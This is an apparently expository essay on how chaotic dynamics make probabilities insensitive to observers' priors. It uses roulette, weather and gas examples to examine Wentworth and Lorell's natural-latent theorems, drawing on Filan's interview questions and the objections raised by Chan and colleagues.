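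The urn shows that dynamics aren't the only source of a suitable map, but they still matter on the wheel. If the wheel keeps the same 36 painted pockets but friction is increased until nearly every push turns it by less than 20 degrees, the colour depends directly on how hard the croupier pushes, and the probabilities are no longer robust. De Canson grants much of this. She says that the method is interesting because it shows that some dynamics are coarse-graining maps of the kind that make probabilities robust. But she maintains that they do this because they are such maps, not because they are dynamics.

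### Bets that reveal no beliefs

Economists have studied the same agreement through betting. According to Machina (2004), in *Almost-objective uncertainty*, any set of possible states with enough geometrical structure contains "almost-objective" events. People whose betting preferences vary smoothly with the event all treat such an event as having nearly the same likelihood, even if they don't maximize expected utility and their choices don't fit a single probability distribution. How they would behave in an idealized casino predicts how they would bet on these events.

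*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) introduces the idea with decimal digits. Suppose two people disagree about an unknown number x between 0 and 1. One has a uniform density, and the other expects large numbers and has the density 2x. The first person gives every digit a 10 percent probability of being 0. The second gives the first digit a 1 percent probability of being 0, the second digit 9.1 percent and the third 9.91 percent. Their probabilities get closer with each digit, so they will accept nearly the same bets on digits far enough along.

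Like the urn, this is a static map. Pivato and Tchouante admit that static constructions can seem "somewhat exotic", since few people care about a number's ninth decimal place. They then prove that mixing dynamics produce the same agreement about ordinary events. Their example is the temperature in Times Square at noon on April 1, 2062. Whether that noon will be warm or cold is a coarse question, but if the weather is a mixing system, the states today that lead to each outcome are as finely interleaved as numbers with different ninth digits. In the limit, people agree even if each has updated on different evidence, provided that the evidence doesn't fix the state exactly. This seems the best answer to the urn, because ordinary questions rarely involve such a finely interleaved pattern unless some process has produced it.

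Pivato and Tchouante need such events for a problem about collective decisions. Two people may both prefer a policy only because they have opposite beliefs about its effects, which makes their agreement a poor guide for society. This can't happen with almost-objective bets, because in the limit all information about a person's beliefs is "effaced" from their preferences. Respecting unanimous preferences over these bets therefore constrains how society weighs people's interests, but not what it should believe.

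This washing out of differences between observers' beliefs also limits what we can infer from their agreement. If two people both accept even odds on red, we don't learn what either thinks of the croupier or whether either is right. We know that agents will bet nearly alike if their beliefs about the initial state are smooth enough and they use the true outcome function. We also know how the dynamics sort initial states into outcomes. Neither fact includes a frequency, so observers could all agree on one half for heads while Diaconis's machine produced heads every time.

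### Weather probabilities

Franklin treats agreement among observers as the mark of objectivity. An "objectification mechanism" is a physical process that gets observers to agree on a probability distribution. Roulette wheels and dice are examples, as is a chaotic system that carries almost every initial distribution to the same long-run distribution. In reply to de Canson, Franklin accepts that coarse-graining matters and proposes a slightly different sense of "objective", in which observers with different information about the initial conditions should agree on the statistics.

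Franklin applies this only to some weather probabilities. If dark clouds cover London and it is raining now, you can be confident that it will still be raining a short time from now, and that confidence doesn't depend on mixing. Chaos dominates later, on a timescale of about two weeks for some weather systems. Over much longer periods, the climate can again be more predictable than it would be if chaos dominated.

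Even in the middle range, forecasters agree more only gradually, as the date they are forecasting gets further away. A forecast for next Tuesday still depends on today's measurements, so two forecasters with different measurements can reasonably differ. They should agree only about dates so distant that today's measurements no longer help.

Franklin also argues that these probabilities are about the world, and here the argument needs more than agreement. One part of it is that the initial spread comes from outside disturbances and quantum events, not from anyone's ignorance. Another is that a coarse description B of the system makes the lower-level details L nearly irrelevant to a later event A:

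P(A | B and L) ≈ P(A | B).

In a deterministic world, this fails if L is the exact state, because the left-hand side is then 0 or 1. Franklin answers that real systems are never free of noise and quantum effects, so nobody could use the exact state. That may be true, but then the noise supports the claim about the world, while the mixing supports only the claim about agreement. De Canson insisted on separating these two claims.

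The question matters in practice because courts have begun to hear claims that large emitters of greenhouse gases helped cause particular floods and droughts. Scientists compare the probability of such an event at present emissions with its probability in a model with lower emissions. Franklin objects that if these probabilities were only degrees of belief, a difference between them couldn't show that emissions had caused anything.

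A less demanding reply starts from Hopf's example of a roulette wheel with stronger drag on one half. The added drag raises the probability of stopping on that half for every observer with a smooth density for the push. Nobody has changed their opinion about the push, so the difference must come from the wheel. A physical cause can therefore make two degrees of belief differ, as long as the observers would have agreed on each of them.

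### Agreement by learning and agreement by dynamics

Observers can also come to agree by learning from the same evidence. In the earlier example, the hidden wheel is either half red or one-third red. Suppose one observer is 90 percent confident that it is half red and the other is only 10 percent confident. Their probabilities of red on the next spin are then 48 and 35 percent. They watch 100 independent spins, of which 50 are red, a result about 360 times as probable if the wheel is half red as if it is one-third red. The first observer is now almost certain that the wheel is half red, and the second is 98 percent confident. Their probabilities of red on the next spin are now 50.0 and 49.6 percent.

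These two observers changed their minds about what they disagreed on, whereas nobody changes their mind when the dynamics produce the agreement. Two observers who know that the wheel is half red, but expect different pushes, agree about the probability of red before the first spin. After recording a million colours, they will still disagree just as much about how far the next spin will go, because the same dynamics that make their disagreement about the push irrelevant to the colour also leave the colours with practically no information about the speeds.

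Robertson and Franklin (2024), in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, quote Engel's phrase for this kind of agreement, "the physics swamps the prior". They add that the agreement is never complete in a system with reversible laws, because such laws don't change the variation distance between two distributions. If two observers of an isolated gas start with distributions 0.5 apart, there will always be some event on which their probabilities differ by 0.5. As the gas mixes, such events become too intricate for anyone to measure.

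Two observers can agree about a system's future and still disagree about its past. If only one of them remembers that a gas started in the left half of its box, that observer can safely ignore the fact when predicting tomorrow's pressure, but not when working out where the gas was an hour ago.

Learning also corrects errors, which the dynamics can't do. If a trickster's pushes made red come up 75 percent of the time, observers who watched the results and had allowed for that possibility would discover this, while observers who relied only on their smooth densities would continue to agree on one half.

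The probabilities in the method are observer-insensitive in a sense that we can now state exactly. Choose an outcome A, a class D of initial densities and a tolerance ε. The probability of A is insensitive, for that class and tolerance, if

|P_f(A) − P_g(A)| ≤ ε for all f and g in D,

where P_f(A) is the probability of A for an observer with density f. On the half-red wheel with 10-degree pockets, let D contain every single-peaked density over the total angle that never rises above 0.0008 per degree. Then ε is 0.8 percentage points for red. Once we have chosen D, the wheel alone determines this number, whatever anybody believes. But the wheel doesn't choose D, and if we add a single density that sits entirely on red strips, ε rises to about 50 percentage points.

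## How arguments for natural abstractions use chaos

In his main physical argument for natural abstractions, John Wentworth claims that observers who want to predict a gas will soon have only the same few useful numbers, however much their minds and instruments differ. He usually uses billiard balls to explain how chaos makes everything else they know useless.

### A row of billiard balls

Imagine balls that roll without friction and lose no energy when they collide. They stand in a straight row with their centres a distance L apart, and each has radius R. A player shoots the first ball along the row but gets the angle wrong by a tiny amount Δθ, so by the time it reaches the second ball it is about LΔθ to one side. The second ball moves off along the line through the two centres. Since the centres are 2R apart when the balls touch, the sideways error tilts this line by about

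(L/2R) · Δθ.

The error grows by the same factor at each later collision down the row. If L is 0.5 metres and R is 2.8 centimetres, the factor is about nine. For small angles the exact factor is L/2R − 1, or about eight, because the balls touch before the first has covered the whole distance L. Even with the smaller factor, an error of a billionth of a radian grows to more than 7 degrees after nine collisions, and the last ball struck then misses the next one. After about ten collisions, the player can no longer predict which way the balls will go.

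In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gives a rougher figure, that each collision about doubles the error. It would then take 30 collisions instead of ten, which makes little difference to the argument. Molecules in air travel roughly 200 times their diameter between collisions and collide billions of times a second, so a prediction of one molecule's path fails within about a billionth of a second.

The total energy is conserved, so a player who knows it to within 1 percent at the start still knows it to within 1 percent after a million collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. For an ideal gas, the corresponding quantities are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Together, these state variables fix the gas's temperature and pressure.

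*The Plan* (2025), an update on the research that Wentworth does with David Lorell, calls this a "territory-first" argument, because it is mostly about the gas and hardly about any mind. A human, an alien and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would all be limited to the same prediction after a short time. This is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability density for a molecule's velocity v is proportional to

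e^(−mv²/2kT),

where m is the molecule's mass, T is the temperature and k is a constant. It is a maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the most spread-out one with the given average energy.

As with the baker's map, reversible laws preserve what the observer knew at the start, but in a form too fine to use. In *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, Wentworth compares this to a pair of coins. If someone flips two coins in secret and tells you they match, you learn one bit about the pair but nothing about either coin. Similarly, the observer of the gas ends up knowing only how the leading digits of the later state relate to digits much further along.

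Wentworth adds that most functions are as sensitive to unknown details as the gas is. A function chosen at random from all those that turn a million input bits into one output bit assigns 0 or 1 to each input as if by a coin toss. If an observer knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits, 2⁵⁰ inputs remain possible, and almost exactly half of them give 1. On average, the observer has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output.

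This calculation treats the 2⁵⁰ inputs as equally probable. An uneven distribution would nearly always give the same result, as long as the observer chose it without looking at the function and gave no single input much probability. But for any particular function, some distribution puts all its probability on inputs that give 1, just as some density makes red certain on any particular wheel.

The summary is useful only if few quantities are conserved, which chaos alone doesn't guarantee. Which quantities are conserved depends on the system. In a perfectly smooth spherical container, for example, the angular momentum of the gas about the centre is also conserved, so the summary must include three more numbers.

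### Two conditions for a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical definition of such a summary. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations, such as the unknown bias of a coin. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
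- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

In practice both conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error ε in each:

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

Here I is the mutual information the two parts still share once Λ is known. H is an entropy, the average number of further bits needed to specify Λ after seeing one part.

For the gas, X₁ and X₂ are the exact states of two separate chunks at equilibrium, and Λ is the temperature. Either chunk alone gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, as the redundancy condition requires. A cubic millimetre of argon at room temperature and pressure contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, so their average energy determines the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree. We have to round the temperature because no finite chunk determines all of its digits. If we round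 to the nearest thousandth of a degree and assume a smooth probability density over temperatures, two such chunks give different rounded values about 0.2 percent of the time.

The mediation condition requires the details of one chunk of gas to carry almost no information about the details of the other once we know the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect this "due to chaos", provided the chunks aren't too close together. They present the gas as an intuitive example but don't prove that it satisfies the condition.

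Their main theorem concerns any variable Λ that satisfies mediation and any variable Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. Since X₁ and X₂ share information only through Λ, and each of them determines Λ′, Λ must determine Λ′ as well. With errors, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy. If two variables are both natural latents, each therefore nearly determines the other, and they carry practically the same information.

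Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. Only a natural latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

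Redundancy in this form requires Λ to be at least nearly a function of each part. A looser definition lets Λ contain some randomness of its own. In a post that introduces the paper and shares its title, *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a latent of the stricter kind exists whenever one of the looser kind does. They then found a fatal flaw in the proof and described the problem as still open.

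### The distribution behind the definition

Both conditions depend on a probability distribution, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob share it. As Wentworth and Lorell state, this means that the two already agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂. Their result shows that agents who make the same predictions can translate each other's concepts. The billiards argument is still needed to show that agents with different priors will come to make the same predictions.

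Their numerical example shows how much the distribution can matter. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The more common side in the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy, because someone who sees only the second batch needs only 0.058 more bits on average to specify it. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines this side to within about 0.12 bits.

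These figures assume that Carol considers all biases from 0 to 1 equally probable. Most of the 0.058 bits come from the 6 percent or so of biases closest to one half, for which the two batches may well have different winners. If she is instead certain that the bias lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and considers all values in that range equally probable, she learns almost nothing about the first batch from the second. The entropy then rises from 0.058 bits to more than 0.99, so the winning side isn't even approximately redundant.

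Wentworth and Lorell also apply the definition over time, to a random process in which one part of the state almost never changes during T steps while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. That part should then be a natural latent between the first state and the last. In the earlier system of two rooms, where the state changes rooms only about once in a million steps, the room it occupies would be a natural latent over 1,000 steps but not over many millions.

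In a deterministic system, mediation can hold only for coarser records of the two states, not for the exact states. The exact state of a gas now determines its exact state in an hour, so the two remain completely dependent even for someone who knows the energy. In the doubling map with a uniform initial density, the exact initial and later states share infinite information at every step. If we record only the first ten binary digits of each state, the records share five bits of information after five steps and none after ten.

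Wentworth's more general result, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. No player can know more about the original message than the previous player passed on, so the information can only fall or stay the same. Since it can't fall below zero, it must level off, and from then on each player passes on practically everything relevant that they heard. *The Plan* concludes that information which travels far in time or space must be approximately conserved. "Information" here again means mutual information, which depends on the distribution, so what is conserved may depend on it too.

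### Filan's questions

In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan challenges Wentworth's claim that observers are uncertain because many states of the balls produce the same observation. Filan objects that the observer is part of the physical world too, and that under reversible laws two different states never turn into the same later state. Wentworth answers that the many-to-one function goes from the state of the balls to what the observer sees, not from one state of the balls to the next.

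Filan then objects that if chaos makes the balls' later positions depend on minute details of their starting positions, the later positions are in effect very precise measurements of those details. He asks why the observer doesn't measure them equally well. Wentworth grants that an observer could by luck start out with a perfect measurement, and that such a world would be coherent, but says we find that people don't have such measurements. He also denies that chaos makes everything a good measurement of everything else. If a later state's first ten digits depend on the first hundred digits of the initial state, they still contain only ten bits of information about those hundred.

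Filan also asks what it means, in a deterministic world, to say that an observer has little mutual information with the balls. Wentworth proposes a test in which one person predicts where the balls are and another measures them to the nanometre. Comparing the two shows how many bits of information the first person had about their positions. This is a good way to measure knowledge, but it requires many trials and compares predictions with observed frequencies. The definition of a natural latent uses the agent's own predictive distribution, which could be badly wrong about those frequencies.

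Wentworth's last answer is that the states of an observer's atoms can't encode both themselves and everything else, unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure. A human body contains thousands of moles of molecules (a mole is about 6 × 10²³), but the rest of the universe contains vastly more. Filan asks whether thermodynamics implies that the universe began in a low-entropy state. "Not that I know of," Wentworth replies. Filan suggests that such a state would be easy to encode, and they move on without settling the matter.

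Filan is right about the physics, since the usual explanation of why entropy increases assumes the universe began with very low entropy. But low entropy doesn't make an exact state easy to encode. A gas squeezed into one corner of a box has lower entropy than the same gas spread throughout the box, yet each molecule still has its own exact position and velocity.

Wentworth's answer about size might fail, though, if the exact initial state had a short description. Suppose the doubling map starts at π − 3. The binary digits of this number look random and never end, but an observer needs very little memory to store the rule "start at π − 3" and can calculate as many digits as time allows. The universe has too many particles for anyone to store a complete list of them, but that doesn't rule out a short rule that generates the list. An observer who knew the rule would assign probability 1 to a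 single initial state. An observer unsure which of a few such rules was right would have a prior concentrated on a few exact states, with no smooth density.

### What "any uncertainty" leaves out

Wentworth says in the interview that any uncertainty about the balls' initial conditions quickly becomes complete uncertainty about where they end up. *The Plan* likewise claims that if an observer has "any uncertainty in the initial conditions", that uncertainty grows until only the conserved quantities remain predictable.

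This isn't true of every kind of uncertainty. If an observer thinks a billiard table is in one of two exact states, there are still only two possibilities after a million collisions. Similarly, an observer of the doubling map might be certain that the binary digits of x are a block of ten that repeats forever. If the observer considers the 1,023 such numbers equally probable, the uncertainty is almost exactly ten bits and never grows. The first ten digits return unchanged every ten steps, so for this observer they are a natural latent between the state at the start and the state ten steps later. For an observer with a uniform density, the first ten digits at these two times are independent, so they share no information for a latent to summarize.

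Wentworth has a further reason to expect maximum-entropy distributions. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem is about when a summary of fixed size can hold everything relevant in repeated independent measurements of one thing, however many there are. For example, the mean and standard deviation are enough if the measurements follow a normal distribution. Under certain conditions, such summaries exist only for exponential families, which are maximum-entropy distributions with fixed averages for certain quantities. Wentworth says he has extended the theorem to networks of causes and effects, but that it highlights the question of why fixed averages should be the right constraints without really answering it. The theorem also assumes that such a summary exists, so it can't show that collisions will bring an observer's initial density to a maximum-entropy distribution.

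If the gas mixes among the states that share an energy, the earlier results on mixing guarantee that observers will agree about coarse variables in the long run, provided they agree on the energy and their distributions are absolutely continuous over those states. For them to agree after a definite time, their densities must also be smooth. Wentworth and Lorell claim that humans, aliens and superintelligences must all end up with the same prediction, but they don't specify either class of densities.

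## Whether insensitivity removes the need to choose a prior

Wentworth's billiards argument leaves open which observers it covers. If we fill that gap with the conditions that the results on mixing require, we get an argument with three premises:

1. Every agent's initial density is smooth compared with the regions of initial conditions that lead to different outcomes at the time in question.
2. By that time, the dynamics have mixed the states that share the same values of the conserved quantities.
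3. All the agents describe the system with the same coarse variables, and the conserved quantities can be read off from these.

It follows that the agents nearly agree on the probability of every later coarse outcome, given the conserved quantities. From this, one would like to conclude that they also agree on what the summary is, namely the conserved quantities. Nobody would then have to pick out one correct prior over initial conditions. (The agents also have to know the true law of motion.)

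The premises imply the agreement about later outcomes, but the agreement about the summary requires a further assumption, which a small example illustrates.

### Agreeing on the odds and agreeing on the summary

This toy model is an original illustration and doesn't come from Wentworth or his critics. A system has a label e, which is either 0 or 1 and never changes, and a number x between 0 and 1, which follows the doubling map. Three agents all treat e and x as independent:

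- Agent A has the density 2x and gives the two labels even odds.
- Agent B has the density 2(1 − x) and is 90 percent sure that the label is 0.
- Agent C gives the labels even odds and is certain that the eleventh binary digit of x is 1, but has no opinion about the other digits.

Each step deletes the leading digit, so after ten steps the original eleventh digit comes first and determines which half of the range x is in. The agents give the upper half these probabilities:

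| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 50.8% | 49.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 50.02% | 49.98% | 100% |
| 11 | 50.01% | 49.99% | 50% |

A and B start far apart and end up nearly the same. C's initial density alternates between 0 and 2 over 2,048 strips, which violates the smoothness premise at step 10. One step later, the map has deleted the digit C was sure about, and C's density is uniform from then on.

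Suppose each agent keeps two records, one at the start and one after ten steps, and each record contains the label and the half that x is in. The label is a natural latent if each record reveals it on its own and the records are independent once it is known. The first condition holds because both records contain the label. As for the second, the two halves share less than a ten-millionth of a bit of information for A and B. They share none for C, who already knows the later half and so can't learn anything about it from the earlier one. C therefore agrees with A and B about the summary, even though it disagrees completely with them about the odds.

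The reverse can also happen. Agent D gives the labels even odds and is certain that the first and eleventh digits are the same, without knowing whether they are 0 or 1. D gives the upper half a probability of one half at step 10, almost the same as A and B. But D is certain that the state will be in the same half at step 10 as at the start, so D's summary needs two bits instead of one, for the starting half and the label.

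Agents therefore have to agree both on the later outcomes and that the earlier record does not help predict them. Smooth densities are enough for this, because a smooth density cut down to one half of the range is still smooth inside that half, and the map soon spreads it out again.

### How much the summary carries

A and B have the same summary, but it doesn't carry the same amount of information for both. A's uncertainty about the label is 1 bit and B's is 0.47 bits, and since the label is conserved, neither figure will have changed after a million steps.

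This is a problem for the theorem about translating concepts, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents agree on the probability of every combination of records, but A and B disagree about the label. The theorem lets agents leave out observations on which they disagree. But if A and B leave out the label and compare only the halves at steps 10 and 20, they agree that the halves have practically nothing in common, so there is nothing left to summarize.

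The difficulty can be repaired in this model. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function of the first part equals some function of the second with probability 1, and the two parts are independent given that shared value. Changing the odds on the label affects neither condition. The two records still always show the same label, and they are still independent given the label, because its odds no longer matter once it is known. The label is therefore a natural latent for every agent who has the same conditional probabilities given the label, whatever odds they start with.

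Translation between summaries also remains reliable when the priors differ. Suppose B uses another summary and can work out the label from it with an error rate that B estimates at one in a million. A's probability for either label is at most five times B's (0.5 against 0.1). If they agree about everything else given the label, A's estimate of the error rate is at most five in a million.

Agents with more extreme odds may no longer agree about the summary. An agent who is 99.99 percent sure of label 0 has only 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about it. Real systems satisfy the conditions for a natural latent only approximately, and if we tolerate errors of 0.01 bits, an empty summary also satisfies them for this agent. If the agent is short of memory, it could reasonably leave the label out.

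The prior over a conserved quantity can also spoil redundancy. Once Carol was sure that the coin's bias was close to one half, she could no longer use one batch of flips to predict the winner of the other. Similarly, if an observer already knows the temperature of a gas more precisely than a small chunk of the gas can reveal, they learn little more from either of two such chunks, so the digits still in doubt aren't redundant. Agents with different priors can count on sharing a summary only if they all consider several of its values plausible.

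### Where smooth densities come from

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth traces an observer's uncertainty to the limited precision of eyes and rulers. This only partly supports the smoothness premise. When an observer takes a reading, the new density is the old one multiplied by the probability of that reading in each state, then rescaled so that its area is one. For an imprecise instrument, that probability varies smoothly with the state, so multiplying by it neither adds stripes to a density nor removes them. If agent C measures the first five digits of x, for example, C is still certain of the eleventh. Limited precision therefore explains why observers don't acquire stripes by measuring, but not why their densities had none to begin with.

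Unknown disturbances do remove stripes, as they did for the density that made red certain on the roulette wheel. But in a deterministic world, a disturbance has to come from outside the system, so C needs a smooth density over whatever is outside. This is easy to grant for a box of gas on a table, but there is nothing outside the universe as a whole.

The best reply on Wentworth's behalf is that assuming a class of priors is much weaker than assuming a single prior. For example, at step 30 of the doubling map, any two agents whose densities have a total variation of at most 1,000 agree on the probability of the upper half to within one part in a million. To disagree noticeably, one of them would need an opinion about the thirty-first binary digit, which means a density with stripes less than a billionth wide.

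The condition on priors is weaker still in a gas. In air, each collision magnifies an error in a molecule's direction roughly 200 times. Twelve more decimal places of precision let an observer predict about five more collisions, which take about a billionth of a second. Within a microsecond each molecule collides thousands of times, and by then only a density with structure finer than one part in 10^2,000 could make a difference. It's hard to imagine evidence that would lead anyone to such a density.

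 This reply succeeds against anyone who says the argument needs a uniform prior, but it still leaves a condition on priors in place.

### Priors on exactly describable states

Some priors break the smoothness condition at every step. Someone who expects the world to be simple might favour initial states with short exact descriptions, for example by halving a state's probability for every extra bit its description needs. The descriptions can be numbered, so the states they pick out have a total length of zero. All the probability lies on single points, and mixing can't spread it.

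In a mild case, an agent gives a 10 percent probability to x being exactly π − 3 and spreads the other 90 percent uniformly. The eleventh binary digit of π − 3 is 1, so at step 10 the agent gives the upper half a probability of 55 percent. At every other step the probability is either 55 or 45 percent, depending on the next binary digit, so it never settles at one half.

This prior also changes the summary. If each record contains ten digits of x instead of one, the answer to "Is x exactly π − 3?" is a natural latent between the records at steps 0 and 10. Either record leaves less than 0.01 bits of doubt about the answer, and the records are independent once the answer is known. The answer carries 0.47 bits for this agent and none for A and B.

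Measurement removes much of the problem. An agent who reads the first ten digits will either rule out π − 3 for good or, if all ten match, become 99 percent sure of it. Adding more candidates changes little. If an agent reads 1,000 digits, fewer than 2^990 numbers have descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so under a uniform density the chance that any of them matches is below one in a thousand. The descriptions that survive will usually do little more than list the digits already seen and add a rule for the rest. The agent's expectations about later digits then depend on how it weighs those rules, which is again a choice of prior.

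Nobody can measure a molecule's position to 1,000 digits, so for a gas the better defence is that the calculation is too hard. Following the molecules in a box of air for a microsecond would require thousands of digits for every coordinate. An agent could know a short rule that specifies the exact initial state and still be unable to calculate how the gas evolves.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) point out in *Natural Abstractions* that information theory ignores this difficulty. They consider scrambling a message with a reversible function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. In information theory, the scrambled version still contains all the information in the original. They mean this as a criticism of Wentworth's definitions, but it could also help him. If a definition counted only the information that an agent can feasibly use, an agent with a short rule for the gas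 might be no better off than anyone else. That would need a proof, because the example of π − 3 shows that chaos doesn't always make the calculation hard.

### Things that last because nothing mixes them

Many of the things people have words for make good summaries because the dynamics don't mix them the way they mix a gas. If you know where one leg of a wooden chair is and which way it points, you know roughly where the rest of the chair is, because the parts hold together. The chair will have the same shape tomorrow because its atoms rarely have enough energy to leave their places. A gene lasts because cells copy it, and an inscription lasts because the stone keeps its shape.

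In the toy model they correspond to the label, and the argument doesn't limit the label to two values. It could be a thousand-letter inscription, and the summary would have to include every letter. As with the gas, chaos alone doesn't guarantee that what remains is small. Chan and colleagues make the same complaint about Wentworth's theorems, which don't show that the summaries are low-dimensional. They agree that summaries in our universe are often low-dimensional, but think the evidence for this comes from examples and intuition.

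Priors over an inscription also keep their influence until somebody reads it. Observers can then come to agree by learning, like those who watched the hidden roulette wheel. The evidence is easy to get for genes and books because so many copies of them exist.

Information can also fade without chaos. In the earlier example of two secretly flipped coins, if you know that the first is fair and think the second has a 90 percent chance of heads, hearing whether they match gives you 0.53 bits about the first coin. You would get none if you thought the second was fair too, so your prior matters a great deal here. But if twenty coins replace the second, each with an independent 90 percent chance of heads, learning only whether the total number of heads among all 21 coins is even gives you about a ten-thousandth of a bit about the first coin. Combining many unknowns can make a prior nearly irrelevant,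 much as repeated doubling does, but only if you regard the unknowns as independent.

A further question is how long information has to last. The Telephone Theorem describes what information survives in the limit of an endless chain, and Chan and colleagues object that most interesting abstractions don't survive that long. For example, the speed at which a gear rotates matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before it could reach another galaxy.

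This objection applies only partly to the earlier system of two rooms. The room stops being a natural latent after many millions of steps, so it is not part of the summary in the infinite limit. But with even odds on the starting room, the room carries most of a bit of information from about ten steps to about 100,000, while ten-digit records of the chaotic number share almost none. Two agents who care about quite different times within that range will still choose the same summary.

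### Who chooses the coarse variables

Wentworth and Lorell assume that agents can agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Chan and colleagues show why this matters with two particles on a line that are either both to the left of a certain point or both to the right. The particles' positions share information, because either one reveals which side both particles are on. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two variables may share no information. For example, suppose the particles are both near +1 or both near −1, with even odds, and each position has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25. The sides of the two particles then share almost exactly one bit, while the centre of mass and the distance are independent.

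A natural reply is that physical influences are local, so the parts should be regions of space. This handles many cases, because mutual information doesn't change if you relabel the states of each part separately in a one-to-one way. Two agents who agree on the regions can therefore describe each region however they like. Only descriptions that combine several regions cause trouble, but a rule against them would exclude some variables that people find natural, such as the centre of mass.

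Locality determines where one part ends and another begins, but not how much detail to leave out of each. In the toy model, suppose the first record contains the eleventh digit of x instead of the first. A and B then both find that this digit shares almost a full bit of information with the half that x is in at step 10. Both digits have two possible values, so neither is simpler in bits. The first digit counts as coarse because it divides the range into two large pieces, whereas the eleventh divides it into 2,048 thin ones. This distinction depends on which values of x are close together, as does the smoothness of a density.

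An agent's instruments often determine what it can record, so better instruments change which summary is right, but in a strongly chaotic system the change doesn't last long. An instrument that reads twenty digits of x lets its owner predict the half at step 10, so the owner's summary contains more than the label. By step 20 this advantage is gone, and the owner has the same summary as everyone else. Similarly, twelve extra decimal places extend prediction in air by a billionth of a second.

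What agents want to predict may also matter. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay critical of the natural abstraction hypothesis, describes natural abstractions as summaries of the information relevant for prediction. Grouping the possible states of a gas by pressure gives different groups from grouping them by the position of a particular molecule, so an agent that cares only about where that molecule is learns almost nothing from the pressure.

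However, after a short time, an agent who cares about the molecule can predict its position no better than the conserved quantities allow, whatever else the agent measured in advance. The agent may have no use for the usual summary of the gas, but it has no alternative summary either. The objection is stronger for solids and records, where many details last and agents with different purposes can keep track of different ones.

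Even agents who keep the same information may organize it differently. Suppose a system has two conserved labels, each 0 or 1. One agent could store both labels, while another stores the first label and whether the two match. Each can work out what the other stores, so the definition of a natural latent treats the summaries as equivalent. Chan and colleagues give the example of a gear's temperature and rotation speed, which an agent could replace with arbitrary mixtures of the two.

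*The Plan* reports some progress on this problem, though it still lists the question of which representations are natural among the next obstacles. The components of a summary can be natural over different pieces of a system, which helps to divide an electronic circuit into separate wires and transistors. In the toy model with two labels, this test favours storing the labels separately if each can be read in a different part of the system, but it favours neither agent if every part shows both labels.
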